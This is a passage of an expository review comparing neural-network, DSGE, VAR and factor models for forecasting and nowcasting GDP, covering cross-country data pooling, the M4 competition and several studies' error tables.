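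Balcilar and colleagues then took the best model of each type and forecast from the end of 2006 to mid-2012 without any new data. The neural network was not among these models. Only the nonlinear DSGE model predicted a recession, with a peak in 2009Q1 and a trough in 2009Q3. The actual peak was in 2007Q4 and the trough in 2009Q2. They take this as a sign that nonlinear DSGE models may be crucial for forecasting turning points. A single late prediction is weak support for that, especially since the model's three data series contained no direct information about mortgages or banks.

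The two comparisons therefore reach different conclusions about neural networks, though not necessarily about the economy. Fen and Undavia's network had about 40 times as many observations as the other, a recurrent state, a built-in linear path from inputs to forecast, and a test period that began in the middle of a deep recession. Any of these could explain why one network matched a VAR and the other was much less accurate than one.

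### Contests since 2025

Recent comparisons use newer machine-learning models but mostly leave out DSGE models, and neither of the two 2026 studies discussed here includes one. Goulet Coulombe's May 2026 test covers six quarterly US variables and includes an AR(4), a factor model, ridge regression, a random forest, LightGBM, a feed-forward network, a pretrained model called TabPFN and the SPF. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) compares a similar set on four variables at one, two and four quarters ahead. The model in it that most resembles an economic model is a neural network with separate blocks for long-run expectations, short-run expectations, the output gap and commodity prices.

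DSGE models have instead become a source of artificial training data. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) uses histories simulated from a Smets-Wouters-style model to train a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to forecast. *Using DSGE and Machine Learning to Forecast Public Debt for France* (Sofianos, Betti and colleagues, 2025) also combines the two kinds of model rather than comparing them. Čapek and colleagues (2026) compare DSGE models with BVARs but include no machine learning.

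Recent work on nowcasting, which estimates growth in the current quarter, gives some reason to expect that overfitting remains a problem. In *GDP Nowcasting Performance of Traditional Econometric Models vs Machine-Learning Algorithms*, Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn (2025) conclude that complex nonlinear models tend to overfit because GDP series are short.

Fen and Undavia's table thus appears to be the latest to compare a DSGE model with machine-learning models over the same quarters. The two kinds of model can also be compared indirectly through the SPF, which studies of both use as a benchmark. The New York Fed's DSGE model was about as accurate as the survey for GDP growth from 2011 to 2019, so a machine-learning model that clearly beat the survey in those years would probably have beaten that DSGE model too. This inference is rough because the studies differ in their data vintages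 and in how much of the current quarter each forecaster had seen.

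## What happens when training data from many countries are pooled

Fen and Undavia trained their machine-learning models and linear regressions twice, once on 211 quarters of US data and once on 2,581 observations from 50 countries, including the US. The inputs and the 46 US test quarters stayed the same, so the comparison is close to an experiment on the amount of training data. They did the same with the Smets-Wouters DSGE model, using the 27 countries for which they could find the necessary series. In that test they estimated the model by maximum likelihood, without Smets and Wouters' priors.

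Pooling stacks the countries' data and fits one set of parameters to all of it. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2019), a survey, notes that a model trained this way usually still forecasts each series from that series' own history. When Fen and Undavia's pooled network forecasts US growth, it therefore takes only US data as input, and the French and Canadian data affect the forecast only through the weights they helped to set in training.

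The table shows each model's RMSE with US data and then with pooled data.

| Model | h=1 | h=2 | h=3 | h=4 | h=5 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (GRU) | 3.46 → 2.35 | 3.37 → 2.52 | 3.01 → 2.50 | 3.23 → 2.62 | 3.30 → 2.60 | −23% |
| VAR(4) | 2.99 → 2.37 | 3.03 → 2.52 | 3.10 → 2.56 | 3.08 → 2.63 | 3.08 → 2.63 | −17% |
| AR(2) | 2.53 → 2.57 | 2.88 → 2.62 | 3.03 → 2.67 | 3.14 → 2.72 | 3.13 → 2.72 | −9% |
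| AutoML | 2.41 → 1.97 | 2.58 → 2.32 | 2.71 → 2.59 | 2.45 → 2.62 | 2.92 → 2.61 | −7% |
| DSGE, maximum likelihood | 3.83 → 3.05 | 4.36 → 3.28 | 4.49 → 3.28 | 4.50 → 3.22 | 4.20 → 3.16 | −25% |

Pooling lowered the error in 23 of the 25 cases. The network's gain is significant on the Diebold-Mariano test at every horizon except five quarters, while AutoML's gain is significant only at one and two quarters.

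With US data alone, the one-quarter error rises with the number of parameters, from 2.53 for the AR(2) to 2.99 for the VAR(4) and 3.46 for the network. With pooled data it falls, from 2.57 to 2.37 and 2.35 for the same three models. In their 2022 version, Fen and Undavia conclude that linear models had been ahead because data were scarce, not because linear models suit the economy. The figures only partly support this, since pooling removed the network's disadvantage but the pooled network only matched a pooled VAR with 13 coefficients.

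### How flexible models did on US data alone

When trained only on US data, the network was less accurate than an AR(2) at four of the five horizons and more accurate by 0.02 points at the other. It could have reproduced a VAR(1) exactly, so much of its error must come from overfitting. But Fen and Undavia used the same 17,000-parameter design for the US and pooled data. A forecaster with only US data would have chosen a smaller network, so the error of 3.46 is a poor guide to what recurrent networks can do with 211 quarters of data.

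AutoML did much better with US data alone. Its RMSE was lower than those of the AR(2) and the VAR(4) at all five horizons, and lower than the RMSE of the DSGE model with priors at four of the five. Only the factor model, which uses 248 series, was more accurate at most horizons. A shortage of data therefore does not rule out machine learning. AutoML can select a heavily penalised regression or a few shallow trees when there are too few data to fit a larger model, although Fen and Undavia do not report what it selected for the US.

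Four quarters ahead, AutoML was more accurate without pooling, with an RMSE of 2.45 against 2.62. The 2.45 is the lowest four-quarter figure of any model in the study and slightly below the SPF's 2.46. This result is probably luck, because the same software scored 2.71 at three quarters and 2.92 at five, and there is no obvious reason why growth should be easier to forecast a year ahead. If chance can move an RMSE by 0.2 or 0.3 points here, it can also do so elsewhere in the table.

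### More data, or different data?

Pooling cut the VAR(4)'s RMSE by 15% to 21%, and the AR(2)'s by 9% to 13% at horizons of two to five quarters. The larger number of observations can't fully explain these gains. By the k/n formula, it should have cut RMSE by less than 3% for the VAR(4) and less than 1% for the AR(2).

Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, derive a more general version of this limit. Averaged over a large number of countries, the difference in squared error between pooled and single-country forecasts depends on

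Δ − h/T

T is the number of periods, and h/T is the estimation error of the single-country forecasts, where h is a constant, not the forecast horizon. Δ is the error added by imposing the same coefficients on countries that differ. Pooling gives more accurate forecasts when Δ is smaller than h/T. Since Δ cannot be negative, pooling can reduce the error by at most h/T, and this limit shrinks as the series get longer while Δ stays the same.

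In the simulations with 20 periods of data, pooled forecasts had a mean squared error up to about 25% lower than single-series forecasts. With 50 periods, most of this advantage was gone, and with 100, the pooled forecasts were often worse. By this reasoning, a country with 211 quarters of data should gain very little from pooling. But the derivation assumes that each country's coefficients stay the same over time. If the US economy behaved differently in the 1950s and 1960s than it does today, old US data also introduce bias, and pooling can help by reducing their influence.

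The pooled data are much more recent than the US data alone. The 49 other countries supplied 2,370 observations, an average of 48 quarters each, while the US series starts in 1951. Pooling therefore changed both the size and the age of the training set.

Pooling could improve forecasts by giving models a better estimate of long-run average growth. Five quarters ahead, an AR(2)'s forecast is close to the average growth rate it learned in training. US growth averaged roughly 3% in the training data and 1.7% in the test period, so an AR(2) trained only on US data would overestimate growth by about 1.3 points, which adds 1.3², or 1.7, to its mean squared error. The pooled AR(2) overestimated growth by only about 0.5 points, which adds 0.2. Pooling lowered the AR(2)'s mean squared error at this horizon from 9.8 to 7.4, so the better average accounts for about 60% of the gain. The same calculation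 for the VAR(4) gives a similar share.

Some of the network's gain from pooling was luck, because nobody in 2008 knew that US growth was about to slow towards the pooled average. Fen and Undavia acknowledge that pooling reduced the models' upward bias and that this contributed to the gain.

Their results for the 2009–2019 expansion, a test period with no recession, fit this explanation. Pooling lowered the RMSE of a VAR(1) from 2.3 to 2.1 at one quarter ahead, and from 3.0 to 2.2 at four and five quarters ahead. The gain was largest at the longer horizons, where the forecast depends most on the long-run average.

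The VAR(4) has the same inputs as the network, so comparing the two also gives a rough estimate of how much the network benefited from more data, apart from everything else that pooling changed. The network's RMSE fell by 32% at one quarter and the VAR's by 21%. Both fell by 17% at three quarters, and at four and five quarters the network's fell by four to seven percentage points more than the VAR's. By this measure, the additional observations account for perhaps ten percentage points of the network's improvement at short horizons and less at longer ones.

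### Where the number of observations clearly matters

Fen and Undavia repeated the linear part of the experiment for every country in the data set, comparing models trained on each country's own data with a single model trained on all countries' data. Most of these countries have far shorter histories than the US, and here pooling helped the model with more coefficients more, as expected when data are scarce. For forecasts one quarter ahead, it lowered the average RMSE of the AR(2) by 7%, from 5.22 to 4.88, and that of the VAR(4) by 40%, from 7.90 to 4.72. With 48 observations, a VAR(4) equation has fewer than four per coefficient.

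They also forecast each country with models trained only on the other countries' data. The VAR(4)'s RMSE at one quarter was 4.70, no worse than with the full pool. The AR(2)'s was 5.07, about 4% worse than with the full pool but still better than with the country's own data. For a country with a dozen years of statistics, other countries' data evidently give better estimates of these coefficients than its own.

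### Leaving out the US, or the years before 1995

To test whether old data were the problem, Fen and Undavia ran two more versions of the DSGE experiment. In one they removed the US from the training data, and in the other they kept every country but dropped data from before 1995. The last row gives the original Bayesian version for comparison.

| DSGE training data | h=1 | h=2 | h=3 | h=4 | h=5 |
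|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US only | 3.83 | 4.36 | 4.49 | 4.50 | 4.20 |
| All 27 countries | 3.05 | 3.28 | 3.28 | 3.22 | 3.16 |
| All except the US | 2.59 | 2.75 | 2.89 | 3.04 | 3.18 |
| All countries, 1995 onwards | 2.77 | 3.09 | 3.22 | 3.26 | 3.28 |
| US only, with Smets and Wouters' priors | 2.79 | 2.95 | 2.89 | 2.80 | 2.71 |

The model forecast US growth about 9% better on average when it was trained without US data. Fen and Undavia's explanation is that only the US had data for all the series from well before 2000, and that the US economy in 2020 was more like France's in 2020 than like its own in 1970.

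If old data explains why leaving out the US helped, dropping that data should have worked at least as well. Removing the data from before 1995 took 140 to 190 quarters from the US series and a few dozen from Japan's and New Zealand's, but kept the recent US data. Compared with the full pool, this lowered the error by 9% at one quarter ahead and 2% at three, and raised it slightly at four and five. At every horizon, the error was 0.10 to 0.34 points higher than when the US was left out. Recent US data shouldn't make a model worse at forecasting the US, so much of that gap is probably noise. Fen and Undavia call these results mixed and accept that chance may have helped the version without the US.

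For the linear models, leaving US data out of the pool kept about 79% of the gain from pooling, excluding the AR(2) at the one-quarter horizon, where pooling brought no gain. US data added little to the pool, even for forecasting the US. The comparison lacks a US-only model trained on about the last 20 years of data. If that model did as well as the pooled models, the use of more recent data would explain the result without any foreign data.

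Adding priors to the US-only DSGE model lowered its RMSE by 27% to 38%, more than the 25% gain from adding 26 countries. The pooled version was less accurate than the Bayesian one at all five horizons. Upward bias makes up about a third of the pooled version's squared error. Removing it would have lowered the one-quarter RMSE to 2.5, but a forecaster would have had to know the size of the bias in advance.

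### How many independent observations are there?

How much information the pooled data hold depends on how closely countries' growth moves together. Suppose growth shocks are equally volatile everywhere and have a correlation of ρ between any two of N countries. The variance of their average is then

(σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With 50 countries and a correlation of 0.2, the bracket is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. One quarter of data from 50 countries is equivalent to data from 50/10.8, or 4.6, independent countries. Adding another 50 would raise that only to 4.8, and the limit is 1/ρ, or 5, however many countries are added. Dividing all 2,581 observations by 10.8 gives the earlier figure of about 240.

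The loss is smaller for the coefficient on past growth because the error in its estimate comes from the product of last quarter's growth and this quarter's shock. If each has a correlation of 0.2 across countries, the products have a correlation of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The bracket is then 2.96, and the data are equivalent to 872 independent observations.

| Correlation between countries | Worth for estimating average growth | Worth for the coefficient on past growth |
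|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,581 | 2,581 |
| 0.1 | 437 | 1,732 |
| 0.2 | 239 | 872 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 195 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the pooled data would be worth less than 211 independent quarters from the US. This calculation assumes that all countries have data for the same quarters. The early US data overlap with few others, so they are worth somewhat more. Fen and Undavia's list also includes both the European Union and more than 20 of its members, which counts some data twice.

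The true correlation is uncertain but may not be small. Lyu, Nie and Yang (2020), in *Forecasting U.S. Economic Growth in Downturns Using Cross-Country Data*, estimate that a global factor accounts for 47% of the variation in US growth measured over four quarters. If the same were true of every country, the correlation between any two would be 0.47. Quarterly growth is noisier, so its correlation should be lower.

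Pooling may also help a recurrent network in a way that this arithmetic does not account for, because the network's gates learn from turning points, which are scarce in US data. Countries such as Thailand, Mexico and Turkey have had crises while the rest of the world kept growing, and each of those crises adds turning points to the training data.

### The case against pooling unlike countries

The standard objection to pooling comes from Pesaran and Smith (1995), in *Estimating Long-Run Relationships from Dynamic Heterogeneous Panels*. When countries' coefficients differ at random, pooling gives a biased estimate of the average coefficient if the model includes lags of the variable it predicts, and more data will not remove the bias. Without those lags, the estimate is unbiased.

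Suppose two countries have the same average growth and equally large shocks. In one, growth's expected deviation from average next quarter is 0.2 times this quarter's deviation, and in the other it is 0.8 times. The average of these two coefficients is 0.5. But shocks last longer in the second country, so its growth has 2.7 times the variance, and least squares gives it 2.7 times the weight. The pooled estimate is therefore (0.2 + 2.7 × 0.8)/3.7, or 0.64. When growth is two points above average, the pooled model forecasts 1.3 points above average for both countries, while the right forecasts are 0.4 for the first and 1.6 for the second.

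*The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) treats differences between countries as a continuing source of bias in cross-country regressions of output. Pooling creates a further problem for a DSGE model, because its parameters are meant to describe behaviour. A pooled depreciation rate is an average over many countries and may not describe any of them.

Fen and Undavia reply that a model needs a minimum amount of data, and that data not drawn from other countries would have to come from the distant past. They argue that the US depreciation rate in 2020 is plausibly closer to the French rate in 2015 than to the US rate in 1960. They also tried giving the network each country's GDP per person, so that it could treat rich and poor countries differently, but this did not improve the forecasts. They take this as a sign that countries are more alike than different.

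This argument is reasonable for forecasting, and the linear results support it, but it is much weaker as a defence of the parameters. In the pooled estimates, 95% of firms leave their prices unchanged in a given quarter, compared with 66% in the US estimates, so a typical price lasts more than four years. The pooled estimate of the central bank's response to inflation is exactly 1 with a standard deviation of zero, which suggests that it hit the edge of its permitted range. The pooled model forecasts better than the US-only version, but it is unsuitable for studying price-setting.

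*Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020) offers a different answer to the objection, from machine learning. Fifty separate VAR(4) equations have 650 coefficients in total, while a single pooled equation has 13, so the pooled model can be made far more complicated and still have fewer parameters. With enough lags or a flexible enough form, its forecasts can adapt to the type of economy reflected in a country's recent history. The paper reports that pooled models do surprisingly well even on groups of dissimilar series.

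Other methods pool the data only partially. *Pooled mean group estimation of dynamic heterogeneous panels* (Pesaran, Shin and Smith, 1999) proposes common long-run coefficients with separate short-run ones. Empirical Bayes works like the Minnesota prior, but with the average across countries as the prior guess. Suppose the US coefficient on last quarter's growth is 0.35 with a standard error of 0.07, the international average is 0.15, and countries' true coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.10 around that average. By the BVAR's weighting formula, the US estimate gets a weight of 0.67, and the combined estimate is 0.28.

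Pesaran and colleagues tested pooling on quarterly house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas, with 60 quarters of training data for each forecast. Full pooling lowered the average squared error by 8% compared with separate models, but it helped in only 61% of the areas. Empirical Bayes lowered it by 10% and helped in 94%. For 187 components of the US consumer price index, full pooling lowered the average error by 12% but made forecasts worse for more than half of the series. Pooling can therefore improve forecasts on average while making them worse for individual members of the pool, so a forecaster who cares only about the US needs to know whether it improves the US forecasts. The study, revised in January 2026, does not cover GDP. Nobody seems to have tried empirical Bayes on Fen and Undavia's data.

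### Foreign data as extra inputs

Lyu and colleagues also used international data, but they forecast only the US and added foreign series as inputs to account for conditions abroad at the time. They started with a factor model like the one the New York Fed uses for nowcasting and added monthly indicators from 77 countries.

With data up to March 2009, the US-only version overstated the four-quarter fall in US GDP to the second quarter by about one percentage point, and the version with all countries overstated it by about 0.6. With data up to June, their errors for the third quarter were about 1.8 and 0.7 points. Other economies had begun to recover a quarter before the US, and the version with all countries could detect this. In normal times the foreign data made almost no difference.

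Two quarters of one recession are weak evidence, and Lyu and colleagues used revised data. They also published one forecast before the outcome was known, in August 2020. For the third quarter of that year, the US-only model predicted growth of 14.9% at an annual rate, and the international model predicted 19.1%. The BEA's first estimate was 33.1%, so adding foreign data improved the forecast but left it 14 percentage points too low.

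Fen and Undavia's models do not use foreign news as an input. Pooling improved their forecasts during the expansion, when foreign news was of little use, which suggests that the two methods help in different ways and that a forecaster could combine them.

### Learning across series in the M4 competition

The best-known success of a shared recurrent network came in the M4 forecasting competition of 2018, which had 100,000 series from many fields, including quarterly macroeconomic ones. According to Uber's *M4 Forecasting Competition*, entries that used only machine learning did worse than standard methods such as ARIMA. The winner, a hybrid, had an average percentage error close to 10% lower than that of the organisers' benchmark, which combined simple statistical methods.

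Its designer describes it in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020). Each series has a few parameters of its own, and all the series share the network's weights. For a quarterly series, the private parameters are four starting seasonal factors and two smoothing coefficients, α and β. The first of these sets how quickly the series' level, l, follows new data:

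l(t) = α × y(t)/s(t) + (1 − α) × l(t−1)

where s(t) is the seasonal factor and β controls how that factor is updated. The software divides recent values by the latest level and by their seasonal factors, takes logarithms and passes them to a stack of four LSTM layers, which forecasts eight quarters at once. It then reverses the steps. If the level is 200, the seasonal factor is 1 and the network's output is 0.01, the forecast is 200 × e^0.01, or 202. Training adjusts the private parameters and the shared weights together.

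Smyl considers learning across many series necessary for machine learning to succeed in forecasting. The M4 data suit this approach better than GDP data do, because M4 had far more series, and they came from many sources, so they probably had fewer shocks in common than 50 countries' GDP.

The part of Smyl's M4 model most relevant to GDP is the separate level it keeps for each series. Because of it, the network only had to learn how a series was likely to move from its current level, not how large the series was. Fen and Undavia's pooled models have no such level, so their US forecasts return to an average drawn from all 50 countries. Giving the US its own fixed average, estimated on data since 1951, would have brought back the 3% growth forecasts that made the US-only models less accurate. An average that follows recent growth, as Smyl's level follows recent data, might have avoided both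 problems.

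## Recurrent networks trained on one country's data

When Fen and Undavia trained their 17,000-parameter network on US data alone, it had only 211 quarters to learn from and mostly forecast worse than a two-lag autoregression. Other researchers have trained recurrent networks on a single country's data using far fewer parameters or many more input series, and some report that their networks beat the economic models.

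### Small networks against a well-tuned BVAR

In their slides *Are RNNs Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, Yavuz, Hallmann and Puglisi (2022) used mostly small networks to forecast quarterly changes in US GDP, the GDP deflator (a measure of inflation), consumption, investment and the federal funds rate. Their benchmark was a BVAR with the tightness of its prior estimated from the data, using a method that Domenico Giannone and two colleagues published in 2015. This makes the comparison fairer than one against a BVAR with a badly chosen prior.

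The first two networks were a plain RNN and a GRU. The third was a GRU that nests a VAR(1), as Fen and Undavia's network does:

forecast of y(t+1) = c + A·y(t) + B·h(t)

Here y(t) is the list of five variables and h(t) is the GRU's state. If B is zero, the forecast is that of a VAR(1), so the network only has to learn what the linear model misses. A penalty on large weights pulls A and B towards zero, and so pulls the forecast towards the constant c. Constant growth means that the level of GDP follows a random walk with drift, which is close to the model that a Minnesota prior shrinks the BVAR towards.

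This network has 94 parameters, which is consistent with a state of only two numbers. The constants and A account for 30 parameters, B for 10, and the GRU's gates and candidate state for the other 54.

The last network used 210 series instead of five. An autoencoder, a network that condenses its inputs and then reconstructs them, reduced the series to fewer numbers, much as a factor model does but without being limited to weighted averages. A plain RNN forecast these numbers, and the autoencoder converted the results into forecasts of the original series.

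The table gives RMSEs for one-quarter-ahead forecasts in percentage points, at annual rates for every variable except the interest rate. The last column averages the five RMSEs after dividing each by its variable's standard deviation.

| Model | Inputs | Parameters | GDP | Inflation | Consumption | Investment | Interest rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RNN | 5 | 90 | 2.54 | 0.87 | 2.27 | 12.53 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
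| GRU | 5 | 210 | 2.40 | 1.04 | 2.35 | 13.16 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| GRU nesting a VAR(1) | 5 | 94 | 2.47 | 1.01 | 2.49 | 11.47 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| RNN with autoencoder | 210 | about 55,000 | 2.15 | 1.08 | 1.68 | 11.32 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| BVAR | 5 | 55 | 2.21 | 1.28 | 2.40 | 11.23 | 0.43 | 0.72 |

The three networks with five inputs had errors 9% to 15% higher than the BVAR's for GDP and 19% to 32% lower for inflation. But a BVAR is a weak benchmark for inflation, since Edge and colleagues found their BVAR less accurate than an autoregression at every horizon.

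Yavuz and colleagues conclude that only the network with 210 inputs outperformed the BVAR, probably because it had more information. They evidently treat the small differences among the other averages as a tie. The BVAR had only five inputs, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from using a recurrent network and how much from the 205 additional series.

Yavuz and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether these are forecast errors. They describe the test as out of sample from 2006 on, but under the results they write that the errors are for training data. The second statement is probably a slip. The GDP errors are about as large as those in Fen and Undavia's test, which covers many of the same years, and a network with 55,000 parameters would normally fit its own training data much more closely than a BVAR does.

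According to the slides, the networks' errors at long horizons were about half the BVAR's, but there are no figures for this. Yavuz and colleagues find the result natural because they trained the networks to minimise long-horizon errors, while a BVAR's coefficients minimise one-quarter errors. This is the difference between direct and iterated forecasts, so a separate linear regression for each horizon, which they did not include, would have the same advantage.

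### Eight quarters ahead in New Zealand

In the master's thesis *Forecasting NZ GDP with LSTM modelling*, Graham (2023) also trained a network to forecast every horizon directly, but found the opposite. The inputs were GDP growth, unemployment, consumer prices, import prices and export prices. The data began in 1990, so the first forecasts, for 2012, used models trained on 88 quarters. The LSTM had 295,216 parameters, more than 3,000 for each of those quarters.

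The table shows RMSEs for non-annualised quarterly growth from 2012 to 2019. VARMAX is a VAR that also includes past forecast errors as predictors.

| Model | h=1 | h=2 | h=3 | h=4 | h=5 | h=6 | h=7 | h=8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.13 | 1.31 |
| VAR(4) | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| VARMAX | 1.13 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.30 | 0.99 | 1.24 | 0.84 | 1.15 |

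The VAR was more accurate than the LSTM at every horizon, significantly so from three quarters on. At eight quarters, the LSTM's RMSE was 2.6 times the VAR's. Growth had a standard deviation of 0.74 points over the whole sample, so from four quarters on the LSTM probably did worse than a constant forecast would have.

The VAR won even though Graham made the questionable choice of differencing all its variables, including GDP growth, which was already stationary. Differencing only the unemployment rate gave slightly larger errors at the first two horizons and smaller errors at most of the longer horizons. Graham also gave the LSTM an advantage by running several versions and keeping the one with the lowest average RMSE, apparently on the same quarters as in the table.

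The LSTM was more accurate than the VARMAX at the first six horizons, although the difference is significant only at two and three quarters. But the VARMAX has seven lags of five variables and 41 coefficients in each equation, estimated from about 100 quarters of data. If it had been the only linear benchmark, the thesis would have appeared to favor neural networks.

Graham also tested the models on the pandemic period, from 2020 to September 2022. The LSTM had the lowest errors, but even its errors were so large that Graham considered none of the forecasts useful.

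### 138 monthly series and a moving average

Networks with many monthly inputs do better. In *A Neural Network Ensemble Approach for GDP Forecasting*, Longo, Riccaboni and Rungi (2021) trained an LSTM and a GRU on 138 monthly US series, including factory orders and exchange rates, using data from 1970 to early 2005. They then forecast growth from 2005Q2 to 2020Q1 without re-estimating the models.

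Their benchmarks were two factor models with the same inputs. One has a fixed intercept. In the other, the intercept α follows recent forecast errors:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (growth this quarter − the model's estimate of it)

Suppose γ is 0.1 and average growth drops by 1.3 points, as it did in the United States between the decades before 2008 and the decade after. The intercept closes a tenth of the remaining gap each quarter, so after two years it has adjusted by 57% of the drop. Smyl's separate level for each series works in much the same way.

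| Model | h=1 | h=2 | h=3 | h=4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model, fixed intercept | 2.91 | 2.99 | 3.03 | 3.00 |
| Factor model, moving intercept | 2.32 | 2.52 | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| LSTM | 2.16 | 2.29 | 2.40 | 2.35 |
| GRU | 2.32 | 2.26 | 2.66 | 2.34 |
| Ensemble | 2.01 | 2.26 | 2.33 | 2.31 |

Letting the intercept vary lowered the factor model's RMSE by 15% to 20%, and replacing that model with the LSTM lowered it by another 4% to 9%. Most of the improvement over the fixed-intercept model therefore came from a single extra parameter. Researchers who compare a network only with the fixed-intercept model would credit the network with all of the improvement.

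The LSTM's remaining advantage comes from the financial crisis. Its one-quarter forecasts are not significantly better than those of the factor model with the moving intercept over the whole test (p = 0.30), but they are significantly better over the first 25 quarters, which include the crisis (p = 0.02). Four quarters ahead, the GRU's advantage is not significant in either period. The test includes no autoregression for comparison, so it is hard to say how strong the better factor model is.

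The ensemble is a weighted average of one factor model and one network, with weights inversely proportional to their mean squared errors so far. If those errors are 4 and 6, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The ensemble's one-quarter RMSE is 13% below that of the better factor model, a significant difference. But Longo and colleagues chose the network for each horizon by its accuracy in the test period, which a forecaster in 2005 could not have done. They used the LSTM at one and three quarters and the GRU at two and four. The results may also contain a misprint, because the ensemble and the GRU have the same two-quarter RMSE to four decimal places, which an average of two different forecasts would hardly ever produce.

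Even so, combining the two kinds of model is sensible. The ensemble's errors are lower than the LSTM's at all four horizons, and averaging would have helped at horizons of one quarter and three quarters even if the LSTM had been the only network available.

### What won in the IMF's study

In *An Algorithmic Crystal Ball*, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Jung, Patnam and Ter-Martirosyan (2018) reported some of the largest gains from machine learning. They forecast growth in seven countries, each from its own data, with 29 to 48 variables and 54 to 123 quarters. They used three methods. The elastic net is a linear regression that penalises large coefficients and sets some to zero. The RNN was a simple network with two layers of ten and seven units. The Super Learner is a stacked ensemble of ten methods, including the elastic net, a random forest and a small non-recurrent neural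 network.

The table shows RMSEs for the next quarter over 2010 to 2016. The benchmark is the forecast in the IMF's own *World Economic Outlook*.

| Country | IMF forecast | RNN | Elastic net | Super Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| United Kingdom | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Germany | 1.18 | 1.55 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Spain | 1.05 | 3.21 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
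| Mexico | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Philippines | 2.33 | 1.83 | 1.09 | 0.54 |
| Vietnam | 1.08 | 1.15 | 1.08 | 0.55 |

The RNN was less accurate than the elastic net, a penalised linear regression, in all seven countries, and it beat the IMF's forecast only in the Philippines. The paper is good evidence for penalised regression and for combining methods, but weak evidence for recurrent networks.

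The errors look small because the target is growth over the past year. When economists forecast that figure for the next quarter, they already know three of the four quarters, so the whole error comes from one quarter's growth. Multiplying by about four to annualise it gives US errors of 3.1 points for the RNN and 2.9 for the IMF. In Fen and Undavia's test of the 2009 to 2019 expansion, the professional forecasters' error was 1.4 and the pooled AR(2)'s was 1.6. The IMF's forecast was therefore a weak benchmark for the next quarter, probably because its economists publish in April and October and work from first estimates, while the models used revised data.

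On the same scale, the Super Learner's US error is 1.3 points, slightly below the professionals' 1.4. When Jung and colleagues extended the test back to 2007 to include the financial crisis, the Super Learner's error rose only to about 1.4. Such a small rise would be remarkable. AutoML and the SPF both had errors near 1.9 in Fen and Undavia's full test, which began in the same crisis.

With annual data, the RNN's one-year-ahead forecasts beat the IMF's in four of the seven countries. This may well be luck, because the test has seven forecasts per country and the British model had at most 25 years of data. Jung and colleagues also tried pooling data from comparable countries. Contrary to Fen and Undavia's result, this consistently made the forecasts worse. Jung and colleagues suggest that the countries' booms and crises differed too much.

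A network's apparent success can also depend on the target it forecasts. In a 2001 study of Canada by Greg Tkacz, described in *GDP nowcasting with artificial neural networks* (Németh and Hadházi, 2023), a feed-forward network beat linear models at forecasting growth over a year but could not beat a constant forecast of quarterly growth.

### Nowcasting the current quarter

A nowcast estimates growth in a quarter that has already begun, or has just ended, before the official figure comes out. Forecasters can do this because employment, industrial production and retail sales are published monthly. Nowcasting is easier than forecasting because most of the answer is already in the data, whereas for next quarter all three months are unknown. Suppose monthly output was 100 throughout last quarter and 101 in the first two months of this one. If the third month is also 101, the quarter's growth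 is 1%. If output falls back to 100, growth is 0.67%.

Forecasting is difficult because the target is quarterly and the inputs are monthly, and because agencies publish the inputs on different dates. Some series are therefore always a month or two behind the others, which economists call the "ragged edge". Factor models handle it well, which is why they are the usual benchmark.

Németh and Hadházi nowcast US growth from the monthly series in FRED-MD. They compared a feed-forward network, a plain RNN, an LSTM, a GRU and a one-dimensional convolutional network, which slides short filters along each series to detect patterns. From 2012 to 2019, with data for all three months of the quarter, the GRU's RMSE was 0.59 times that of a constant forecast and 0.94 times that of a factor model. The convolutional network's ratios were 0.63 and 1.00.

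They then extended the test to mid-2024, which included the pandemic. The convolutional network was now the most accurate. Its RMSE was 0.20 times the constant forecast's and 0.52 times the factor model's, and both differences were significant at the 10% level. The LSTM and GRU were less accurate than even the plain RNN.

Most of that improvement comes from a few quarters. GDP grew at an annual rate of 33.1% in the third quarter of 2020, by the BEA's first estimate. A constant forecast of 2% misses by 31 points, and that miss alone would produce an RMSE of 4.4 over the 50 quarters of the test. The fall in the previous quarter was nearly as large. A nowcaster could detect both swings in the monthly data, since the April 2020 collapse in employment was public by early May. Someone forecasting a quarter ahead in February had no such data. The ratio of 0.20 therefore has little bearing on forecasts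 of quarters beyond the current one.

Németh and Hadházi also found that eight months of inputs usually worked as well as longer sequences. Over the period that included the pandemic, shorter sequences were better for every network. The gates in an LSTM or GRU are meant to preserve information over long spans, so in this task they add parameters without much benefit. This weakens the usual reason for choosing gated networks, though it doesn't settle whether long memory helps when forecasting a year ahead.

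The 2008–09 financial crisis had a similar effect on one study's results. According to Németh and Hadházi, Julius Loermann and Benedikt Maas found in 2019 that a feed-forward network's nowcasts had an RMSE 17% lower than a factor model's from 1999 to 2018. More than half of the gap in squared errors built up between the end of 2008 and the end of 2009.

In the doctoral thesis *Opening the Black Box*, Attolico (2025) nowcast Singapore's growth from about 70 variables, with methods that included a GRU, a feed-forward network, penalised linear regressions and regressions on a few components. The two networks typically had errors 40% to 60% below those of a random walk, an AR(3) and a factor model, but so did the penalised regressions and the regressions on components.

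### Results from 2026

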